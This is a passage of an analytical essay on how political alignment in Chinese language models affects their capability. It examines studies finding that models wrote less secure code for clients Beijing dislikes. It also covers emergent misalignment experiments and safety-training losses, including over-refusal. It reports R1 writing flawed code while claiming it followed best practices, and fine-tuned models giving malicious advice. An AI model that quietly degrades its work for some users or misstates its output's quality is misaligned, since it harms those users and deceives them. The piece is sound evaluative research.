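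For such a user, the kind of failure matters more than its cause. A refusal is obvious, and the user can ask another model. Slogans are nearly as easy to recognise. Omissions and made-up facts do more damage because they look like ordinary answers. In Pan and Xu's test, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the questions and got about 22 percent completely wrong, so counting only refusals would miss much of the problem. Pan and Xu add that people who already know the subject learn little from these questions anyway, while those who ask a model for basic facts are the least able to notice what is missing.

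Analysis suffers more than fact-finding. A user can look up a missing date, but judging how Beijing might respond to sanctions requires weighing motives, precedents and internal disagreements. R1 does none of this when it skips its reasoning, and does it badly when it starts from the official position. CEIAS warns that foreign-policy analysis with these models could be unreliable for this reason, even when it concerns countries other than China.

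Withheld answers should therefore count as lower performance on this kind of work, but not as evidence that the model has become less able. The distinction also affects the remedy, because another model, an edited copy or a different form of request can often recover a withheld answer but would not restore a skill the original had lost. Evidence from Naseh and colleagues suggests that a company that already has the relevant reports can get an uncensored summary of them from R1. The company should be much more cautious about asking R1 what the reports mean.

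## The case for a wider cost: coding for politically sensitive clients

The failures described so far happen when someone asks about politics or something close to it. Some security researchers think political training also leaves a model with unwanted associations to certain names, which make its work worse whenever one of those names appears, even if the task is to code a login page or a payment form. They have tested this mostly with code, because a security flaw in a program is easier to identify than a flaw in an essay.

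The argument rests mainly on CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, published in November 2025, and the company Hirundo's test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, published in October 2026. Both found that the models wrote less secure code for clients that Beijing dislikes. But the gaps are small compared with the random variation in the results, and neither study separates the effect of political training from other possible causes.

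### CrowdStrike's test of R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full R1 model from its downloaded weights, without DeepSeek's online filters. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as web development and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. It began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", to which the researchers added a client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The tasks did not depend on who the client was.

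They tried 121 versions of this prompt, including one with no client. They ran each version five times on each of the 50 tasks, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. Another language model rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its ratings, a CrowdStrike analyst rated 85 randomly chosen responses by hand, and the rating model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

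When no client was named, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a column for the national security site Lawfare, gives 16 percent for a Western model in the same comparison, so R1's code was normally of competitive quality. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. This increase of 8.2 percentage points is 43 percent of the starting rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. CrowdStrike also says that several modifiers, including mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no separate figures for them.

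When asked for code to process PayPal transactions for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, used an insecure method to read users' data, and produced invalid PHP. Its response still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community, but anyone on the internet could open the admin panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

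R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. Western models almost always wrote it. When R1 refused, its reasoning trace often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with snippets of code, followed by a one-line apology. These plans are unusually clear evidence that R1 was able to write programs it refused to write. By contrast, Naseh and colleagues found empty traces when they asked R1 political questions.

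These refusals make the quality of the remaining Falun Gong code harder to judge. If R1 refused some kinds of task more than others, the 55 percent it completed would be a different mix of tasks from the full set of 50. That difference could then explain a higher share of vulnerable code.

### Whether chance could explain the Tibet result

Each version of the prompt has 50 × 5 = 250 responses. The usual measure of how much a gap between two percentages varies by chance is its standard error. With p₁ = 0.19, p₂ = 0.272 and n = 250, it is

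√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 0.0375

or about 3.75 percentage points. The observed gap is 8.2 ÷ 3.75, or about 2.2 standard errors. If CrowdStrike had planned this one comparison in advance, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, which most researchers would accept as significant.

But the company compared 120 clients with the version that had no client. Even if no client had any effect, one or two of the 120 would still be expected to show an increase this large by chance. A standard correction for this many comparisons would require a gap of about 14 points. The repeated tasks add more uncertainty. Five answers to the same task tend to be similar, so the 250 responses provide less evidence about coding in general than answers to 250 different tasks would.

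Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had chosen a particularly bad case, and assumed that prompts about Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system gave less dramatic results. CrowdStrike's statement that several modifiers were significant partly addresses this suspicion, but it would be more convincing if the company had published the figures and said whether it had corrected for the number of comparisons.

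CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle this. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 12 general settings (one blank) and 9 political or geographical options (one blank). If the researchers combined every general setting with every political option and used the named organisations alone, they would have 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 versions, exactly the number they report. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions and 3,000 responses. Comparing these with the 3,000 responses that have the same settings but no political phrase would give a standard error of about one point, before allowing for the repeated tasks, so even a three-point effect would be fairly clear.

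That comparison would also fix a flaw in the published one. The prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet differs from the baseline in both the type of system and the location, so the control system alone could account for some of the increase. CrowdStrike tested a prompt about a control system with no location but did not publish the result.

The automated judge is another possible source of error. Ordinary mistakes would mostly make a real difference between clients harder to detect, but a bias could create a false one. Code for a Uyghur group may well contain the word "Uyghur" in a page title or a comment, and the judge might rate the code more harshly because of it. CrowdStrike does not mention hiding such names from the judge.

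### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo avoided the problem of a biased judge by attacking the finished programs. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, describes how the company had the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users could register, log in and store a secret. Only the client in the system prompt changed. Hirundo then tested each app with BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs apps and tries ready-made attacks on them. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

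The model wrote 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. It also wrote 190 for each of two neutral prompts, one with no client and one for a football fan club. Hirundo then added an instruction to write secure code and generated 70 apps each for the US contractor and the two neutral prompts.

Luria headlines the results as relative increases of 19, 27 and 28 percent. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* gives the underlying shares:

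| Problem | Client Beijing might oppose | Comparison client |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US contractor: 70% | Chinese contractor: 59% |
| Hackable, with the security instruction | US contractor: 74% | Neutral: 59% |
| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong group: nearly half | Neutral: about a third |

Hirundo's own tests found that all three gaps were unlikely to be due to chance. By the same calculation as for R1, the two gaps between US contractors and their comparison clients are each about 2.3 standard errors, so they are about as strong as CrowdStrike's Tibet result. Hirundo made far fewer comparisons, which makes a chance finding less likely. However, it chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Even if the result is real for this app, it may be weak evidence about the other ten tasks, let alone programming in general. Hirundo also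 acknowledged choosing the US and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases.

Uren (*Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, 2026) accepts that the difference is statistically significant but points out that the model wrote poor code for everyone. More than half of the Chinese contractor's apps failed too. Anyone who used this model without checking its work would have a security problem, whoever the client was.

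Comparing two contractors also can't show which one received unusual treatment. The model might have written worse code for the American company, better code for the Chinese one, or both.

### What happened after Hirundo removed the censorship

Hirundo then repeated the experiment on a copy of Qwen3-Coder that it had retrained to remove the political alignment, which the company calls Westernization. The retraining cut the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda from 46.6 to 4.0 percent on Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions. None of the three gaps in the table was still statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model produced working apps and hackable apps at about the same rates as the original. Like the benchmark scores of other decensored Qwen models, this is evidence against a general loss of ability.

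Luria concludes that the weakness is in the weights and that removing the alignment removes it. The first claim is true, since Hirundo ran the model itself, as CrowdStrike had. But it does little to identify the cause, because every kind of training changes the weights.

The second part needs more evidence than a loss of significance. Suppose the gap between the US and Chinese contractors fell from 11 points to zero. Each gap has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the change has a standard error of √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 6.9 points. The fall would be only 1.6 standard errors, too little to be confident that the retraining had changed anything. Three gaps shrinking together is stronger evidence than one, but Hirundo had picked those gaps because they were large, and unusually large differences tend to shrink when measured again. Running the original model a second time would have shown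 how much they shrink without retraining.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that one significant gap also remained, with the altered model still writing worse code for the US contractor than for neutral clients. Hirundo interprets this as a shift in what affects the code, from the client's country to the type of organisation. If so, part of the original problem may have been a response to defence work, and there is no obvious reason why political retraining would remove that.

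Both companies benefit from public concern about these models. CrowdStrike sells security software and threat intelligence. Hirundo sells a platform for removing unwanted behaviour from language models, and uses its study to advertise the altered version of Qwen3-Coder. Their results therefore need outside replication, but anoni.net had found none by 1 November 2026. Hirundo has published the altered model, and BaxBench is public, so other researchers could repeat most of the work.

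### Booz Allen's wider comparison

The consulting firm Booz Allen, which does much of its business with the US government, tested more models. Its paper *What's in America's Code?* compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt named a US federal agency. The increase was 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder, and 20 and 5 percent for the other two. Claude showed no increase.

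The remaining Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, does not fit well with the theory that political training causes the gap. Its code did not get worse for the federal agency, although it refused political requests, citing Chinese law. In the CEIAS study of political answers, it also switched to Chinese official messages more often than any other model tested. If political conformity generally made code worse for Beijing's opponents, Kimi should have been one of the clearest examples.

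Booz Allen's figures are hard to interpret for other reasons. The researchers made 3,389 test runs but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. An increase of 130 percent could be a few extra flaws if the starting number was low. The researchers also write that the Chinese models refused every task aimed at China and carried out the matching task aimed at Russia. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives refusal rates from 8 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80 percent for MiniMax M2.5 on subjects that Beijing treats as off-limits, which is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's account.

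Booz Allen (2026) recommends that the US government ban the models it tested. Help Net Security reports a more cautious description of the evidence, as a snapshot from one experiment that does not establish that any flaws were inserted deliberately.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly at unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with vulnerable code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

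Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this and found that it did not require code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice stayed normal. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

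To find out why, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. They found a feature, or direction in that activity, associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving models behave more normally. The explanation is that the model learned during pretraining how such characters talk, and the easiest way to learn wrong answers in one field is to become more like them in general.

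Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open-weight models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of a model's internal activity before the model had been trained to misbehave.

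Political training resembles these experiments in one respect, because an answer that confidently repeats a false official account of Tiananmen is subtly wrong. Thousands of such answers could plausibly teach a model more than the false claims themselves.

The rest of the comparison fits badly. A model with emergent misalignment misbehaves across many subjects, whereas R1 wrote reasonably secure code unless the client was politically sensitive. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is stronger on some questions than others, which narrows the difference a little. But Wang and colleagues also removed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples. DeepSeek's last stage of training rewarded correct reasoning and helpful answers on a far larger scale, which should have removed any general tendency to misbehave.

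A bad association tied to specific names could survive ordinary training, because the training examples seldom mention Falun Gong and would do little to change it. CrowdStrike proposes that R1 learned to connect such names with something negative and produced worse work in response to them. This is a plausible guess, but it doesn't depend on emergent misalignment, and calling it that makes it seem supported by experiments that found something different.

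Those experiments also weaken the conclusion Hirundo draws from its altered model. If a few hundred harmless examples, even on unrelated subjects, can undo a misalignment, then a gap that disappears after retraining may not have been caused by what the retraining was meant to remove. To support its conclusion, Hirundo would have to give another copy of Qwen3-Coder a similar amount of training on unrelated subjects, such as cookery and gardening, and show that the gaps remained.

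### Other explanations

The associations may come from pretraining. The Chinese web contains a lot of official text that describes Falun Gong as a criminal cult, and a model could learn the connection from it before any political training began. In an experiment reported by Fortune, extra training on state-scripted texts did change how a model described China's government.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found the same pattern, often more extreme. Meta chose Llama's pretraining text, so the pattern is less likely to come from an unusual amount of Chinese material there. Llama may have picked it up from R1's answers. But Naseh and colleagues found that this Llama model hardly ever produced R1's stock political replies, so the coding problem does not seem to depend on the refusal habit. A smaller model may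 also be more easily disrupted by any odd prompt. Testing the original Llama would help separate these possibilities. CrowdStrike did test a Western model of the same size, but does not name it.

Hirundo has found a related bias outside programming. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) tested small models that decide which requests an AI system should restrict. Several companies had built theirs on Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request warranted restriction, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than similar requests about other places. An OpenAI model showed a gap of about zero, which suggests that Qwen had passed on an association with China. But Google's model showed a gap of 5.1 points, and Google does not train its models to satisfy Chinese regulators, so some of this bias can arise without political training.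 Hirundo's patches reduced the bias by 46 to 82 percent in 17 models and left their accuracy on 110,520 other requests almost unchanged, so the association had distorted decisions about China without making the models noticeably worse at the rest of their job.

Models may also write worse code for any client they have learned not to help. The traces contain some direct evidence for this. Before one refusal, R1 wrote that assisting Falun Gong "might be against policies". In Booz Allen's test, MiniMax M2.5 referred to a rule against helping with military systems but wrote the requested air-defence code anyway, with more flaws than usual, including six references to software packages that did not exist. The rule was a general ban on military work, of a kind that a Western company might also adopt. A model that is deciding whether to help a client could use less of its reasoning on the program,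 or it could comply only partly with the request.

If this is right, political training matters because it makes the model treat more clients as suspect. It would be the cause of worse code for Falun Gong, while worse code for an American defence contractor might come from ordinary safety training. This is consistent with the gap that remained after Hirundo removed the censorship.

Or the models may just be sensitive to odd prompts. Researchers have suspected this since the first coding assistants. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested whether small changes to a request, such as replacing "delete" with "remove" in a comment, affected how often GitHub's Copilot wrote vulnerable code. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reviews later work and reports that superficial changes of wording consistently alter performance. An instruction to write a web form would not normally mention "an industrial control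 system based in Tibet", and the phrase might distract even a model with no political training.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found little sign that irrelevant details in a prompt make code less secure. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B prompts that described users of different backgrounds. A security scanner flagged only 40 issues in Gemini's code, affecting less than 0.2 percent of the outputs. The issues did not cluster around any group, but there were too few for a meaningful comparison. Booz Allen found that standard scanners miss many of the flaws that matter, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that odd prompts cause insecure code.

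Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* lists deliberate sabotage among the explanations that a CrowdStrike executive and other experts offered for the company's first results. None of the studies found evidence of intent, and a saboteur would have had little reason to produce invalid PHP, because a developer would notice it at once.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

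These explanations predict different results in models and prompts that researchers could test fairly cheaply:

| Test | Political training | Pretraining text | Suspect clients | Odd prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw pretrained model, taught only to follow instructions | No gap | Gap | Probably no gap | Gap |
| The finished Chinese model, with odd but harmless clients | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gap |
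| A Western model, with clients it often refuses | No gap | Possible gap | Gap | Possible gap |

For the second test, a researcher could use an industrial control system in Bhutan or a payment form for a Welsh choir. CrowdStrike's list has nothing like this. Apart from the United States and the Islamic State, it names only places and groups that Beijing considers sensitive. Booz Allen included a restaurant and a photographer's website, which are harmless but ordinary.

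Both companies named the Islamic State as a client in their tests, and this could help with the third test. According to Slashdot, CrowdStrike said that Western models won't help with Islamic State projects. If they sometimes do, and the code is worse than usual, then models with no Chinese political training have the same weakness. Neither CrowdStrike's November article nor Booz Allen's appendix reports how secure that code was.

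A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on refusals and party-line answers and another on the same number of answers about a neutral topic, then ask both to write code for Tibetan and Bhutanese clients. The small Qwen models that Naseh and colleagues trained with different numbers of censored answers about Taiwan would be suitable. If political training is enough to cause the problem, the models trained on more of those answers should write less secure code for a Taiwanese client but equally good code for a Bhutanese one. No one appears to have published such a test.

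No one has published results for CrowdStrike's tasks on R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1, the decensored copies of R1. If the gap remained in both, it would be hard to attribute to political training. If it disappeared from both, researchers would still need to test a copy of R1 given an equal amount of unrelated retraining, since any retraining might remove the gap.

Even a confirmed gap would be a narrower harm than a loss of programming skill. R1 writes a secure payment form when the prompt leaves out Tibet, so it has the skill. A developer can often avoid the problem by keeping the client's name out of the system prompt, although the name may still appear in files that a coding agent reads. Hirundo's results suggest that asking for secure code instead is not enough, since 74 percent of the US contractor's apps were hackable even with that instruction.

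## How the cost compares with that of other alignment training

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Like political training, it relies on example answers and reinforcement learning, so its measured effect on capability is a reasonable guide to the effect of political training. If safety training reliably makes models less capable, political training probably does too.

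Measured losses from safety training range from nothing to an average of 39 points across several reasoning tests. That variation seems to come much more from how the developer did the training than from what the model learned to refuse. A model should therefore lose very little capability when a large developer mixes a few political examples into a huge amount of reasoning practice, but it could lose a lot if a company adds a batch of stock replies after the model is finished. The comparison is a weaker guide to the effects of teaching a model to state falsehoods, which is one part of political training.

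### Where the idea came from

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax. The best-known early case is in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences to make it follow instructions better, and the model's scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

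### What *Safety Tax* measured

Researchers returned to the question when reasoning models appeared, because the models' long chains of reasoning seemed easy to disrupt. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. They fine-tuned one copy on each of two safety datasets, going through 1,000 examples five times.

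Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, a sample from a collection called SafeChain, has long reasoning traces that lead to a safe answer. The team then gave each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average of the three | Harmful answers |
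|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before it learned to reason | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average reasoning score by 31 points, to below that of the Qwen model before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

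They repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models of the same size, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and a model called LIMO:

| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning, but the LIMO result points to a different explanation. After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, so the training itself must have caused the loss, not a gain in safety. DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a closely related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they were already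 in a style that the model used.

The size of the loss also varies between laboratories. Xie and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with much the same settings, and its MATH-500 score fell by 18 points instead of 43.

### Why short refusals cost more

Fine-tuning a model only on refusals doesn't penalise changes that make it worse at other tasks, such as geometry. It can therefore overwrite skills the model learned earlier, and the risk grows with the amount of new data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on 100, 300 and 600 refusals, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 percent with the smallest set to 16.4 percent with the largest.

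But overwriting doesn't explain why short refusals do so much more damage than long ones. A reasoning model solves hard problems by writing out thousands of words of reasoning. The 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal each contain only a sentence or two of reasoning, so a model trained on them may also write very little when it works on a mathematics problem.

Training a model to answer without long reasoning can make it much less capable, even when the training has no safety content. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on solutions to mathematics problems, with the long reasoning removed. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its average response shrank from 10,576 tokens to 619, and its score fell from 51.67 percent to 11.25 percent.

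In this case the team could be sure that the original skill had survived, because they had trained only an extra layer and frozen the model's other weights. Switching the layer off restored the original scores. *Safety Tax* changed all the weights, so overwriting some of the original skill may have added to the losses it reported.

Some of the drop in scores may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues tried a third dataset, R1-ACT, whose examples contain brief reasoning about whether a request is harmful. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, while guessing among the ten options would score about 10 percent. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused, used the wrong format or ran past the 5,000-token limit. Xie and colleagues also found that models trained on fixed refusals kept repeating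 phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they think this helps explain why the models' answers to mathematics problems changed so much.

Clumsy training can teach a model to refuse even an algebra question. The benchmark will count the refusal as a wrong answer, which makes it harder to separate the model's ability from its willingness to answer.

R1-ACT also shows that adding reasoning to the examples isn't enough. It cost the 7-billion-parameter model almost as much as DirectRefusal did. Xie and colleagues had more success by asking the model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. These are the average reasoning scores, in percent, for a model that began at 57.8:

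| Safety examples | Used as written | Rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 (reasoning based on a written policy) | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

The rewritten DirectRefusal examples trained the model to refuse the same questions, and it still refused or safely answered 96 percent of the harmful prompts. Changing only the wording recovered 30 of the 39 lost points. This is the best evidence that the loss in capability depends mainly on the form of the examples.

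### Methods that try to avoid the tax

Sun and colleagues, whose definition of the tax appeared earlier, also propose a way to remove it. Their method, SAVeR², begins with 100 safety examples and then uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests, and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. At each step, the software checks whether the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r. If their inner product is negative, it replaces g_s with

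g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes exactly the part of the safety step that would have lowered the reasoning score. With the earlier toy values, g_s = (−0.2, 1) and g_r = (1, 0), the inner product is −0.2 and the corrected step is (0, 1). The model moves just as far towards safety, and its reasoning score stays where it was.

This holds only approximately, because the correction removes the part of the loss proportional to the step size η but leaves a smaller part, proportional to η², that can build up over many steps. The correction also protects only the skills that the reasoning problems exercise.

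Sun and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek's distilled models. The general average covers five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, including LiveCodeBench:

| Model size | Safety average | General average | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.98 → 82.66 | 45.94 → 47.39 | 13.25 → 13.86 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 → 92.80 | 65.50 → 64.82 | 39.76 → 33.73 |
| 14 billion | 65.80 → 94.28 | 73.35 → 73.84 | 50.00 → 51.20 |

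They describe this as effectively eliminating the tax. That is close to true on average, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points in programming even though the training included programming problems. The percentages are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so the loss is ten problems and could be partly due to chance. When they trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

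The correction may matter less than the reasoning problems in the training mixture. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.60 on MATH-500 and 32.53 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.06 and 33.73 for the full method. Without the reasoning problems, it scored 90.60 and 30.13. Both sets of losses were much smaller than those in *Safety Tax*.

The five rival methods that the team ran on the same model lowered its general average by 2 to 6 points. A few points is probably a fairer estimate of how much ordinary safety training lowers a small reasoning model's scores than the large losses from DirectRefusal. When Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on rewritten refusals, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7 and its reasoning score rose from 57.8 to 59.2.

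### The same training can help one model and harm another

Zhu and colleagues also trained models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences meant to make answers more helpful, honest and harmless. Because the new training sat in a separate layer, they could adjust its strength afterwards. For each next token, they blended the raw scores from the model with and without the layer:

blended score = λ × (score with the layer) + (1 − λ) × (score without it)

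At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before the training, and at λ = 1 it behaves as trained. Values above 1 exaggerate the training's effect. For example, if a word scores 2 without the layer and 3 with it, λ = 2 gives it a score of 4.

Two models of similar size responded very differently:

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
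| 0 | 82.22 | 57.01 | 71.39 | 59.78 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 60.05 | 70.80 | 59.80 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 60.65 | 70.37 | 59.91 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 57.92 | 70.03 | 60.04 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 54.74 | 69.31 | 60.01 |

Over the whole range, Qwen lost 17 points in arithmetic and Llama lost only 2. The figures for λ = 1 are more relevant to real training, because nobody releases a model at twice its trained strength. At that setting, Qwen had lost 9.5 points and Llama had gained 3.6. Qwen started with much better arithmetic, so it had more to lose, but Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

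The MMLU scores barely changed, so the training can't have erased much general knowledge. It more likely changed how the model responds to prompts. In one of the team's examples, a model solved a logic puzzle about coloured cars in a car park. When asked to list the car colours from last to first, it instead listed popular car colours, beginning with black, white and silver. When the team added "according to the above passage", it listed the right colours in the right order. UltraFeedback contains only single questions with single answers, so the model had learned to treat every message as a new request. Training it for longer beforehand on conversations with several turns prevented most of the decline.

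If the same preference data can raise one model's arithmetic score and lower another's, as in these results, then a measured effect of political training on Qwen would be weak evidence of its effect on DeepSeek or Kimi.

### How DeepSeek mixed its training

*Safety Tax* presents its two-step procedure, training on reasoning and then on safety, as a simplified version of how DeepSeek made R1. But DeepSeek never trained R1 on safety examples alone, which is the most important difference between the two procedures.

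According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the main round of fine-tuning used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing, translation and factual questions. In the paper's more detailed count, 177,812 of the 804,745 examples, or 22 percent, cover general subjects. These examples average 1,420 tokens, compared with 6,094 for mathematics, so they supply only about 6 percent of the text.

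DeepSeek has not published how many of the general examples were political. If one in twenty were, there would be about 9,000, or 0.3 percent of the training text. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, safety examples made up all of the training text. China Unicom also mixed reasoning examples into its compliance training, and the capability losses were small.

The last stage of reinforcement learning also combined different kinds of training. It ran for 1,700 steps and rewarded correct reasoning throughout, but DeepSeek used general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps, because it had found that using such rewards for longer could backfire. In one test, the model's answers earned increasingly high ratings for helpfulness while its results in programming contests got worse. The training that DeepSeek limited to avoid this loss of capability had nothing to do with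 politics.

DeepSeek accepted another small loss of capability to make R1's reasoning easier to read. During reinforcement learning, the model began switching between Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left mathematics performance about the same and made programming performance slightly worse.

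### Why R1-Zero's higher score is not a political effect

DeepSeek's earlier model R1-Zero scored 75.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the finished R1 scored 71.5. Since R1-Zero had no safety training, someone looking for the cost of censorship might point to those 4.3 points. The scores from each stage of R1's development rule out most of that explanation:

| Model | What DeepSeek had just added | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
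|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning only | 75.8 | 77.9 |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 66.1 | 59.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with the language reward | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | The 800,000 mixed examples | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and safety | 71.5 | 79.8 |

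(The 77.9 for R1-Zero comes from the later version of the paper. The figure of 71.0 that others have quoted is older.)

The GPQA score was lowest after the first stage, when DeepSeek taught the model to reason in a more conversational style. DeepSeek attributes the loss of reasoning performance to that stage's small dataset. Any political examples were more likely to be among the 800,000 mixed examples or in the final stage, and the score rose slightly at both. DeepSeek also trained R1 from the raw pretrained model rather than from R1-Zero, so R1 did not start with R1-Zero's skills and then lose them.

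Political training in the last two stages could still have made R1 slightly less capable without the loss showing, because DeepSeek was adding reasoning training at the same time. But the gap between R1-Zero and R1 isn't evidence that it did.

### Leaving material out

Developers can make a model less useful for a forbidden purpose by leaving the relevant material out of its training data, as well as by training it to behave differently. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent.

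Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, K3.1 Pro. This is a real but narrow loss of capability. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company calls K3.1 Pro its most capable open-weight model of that size.

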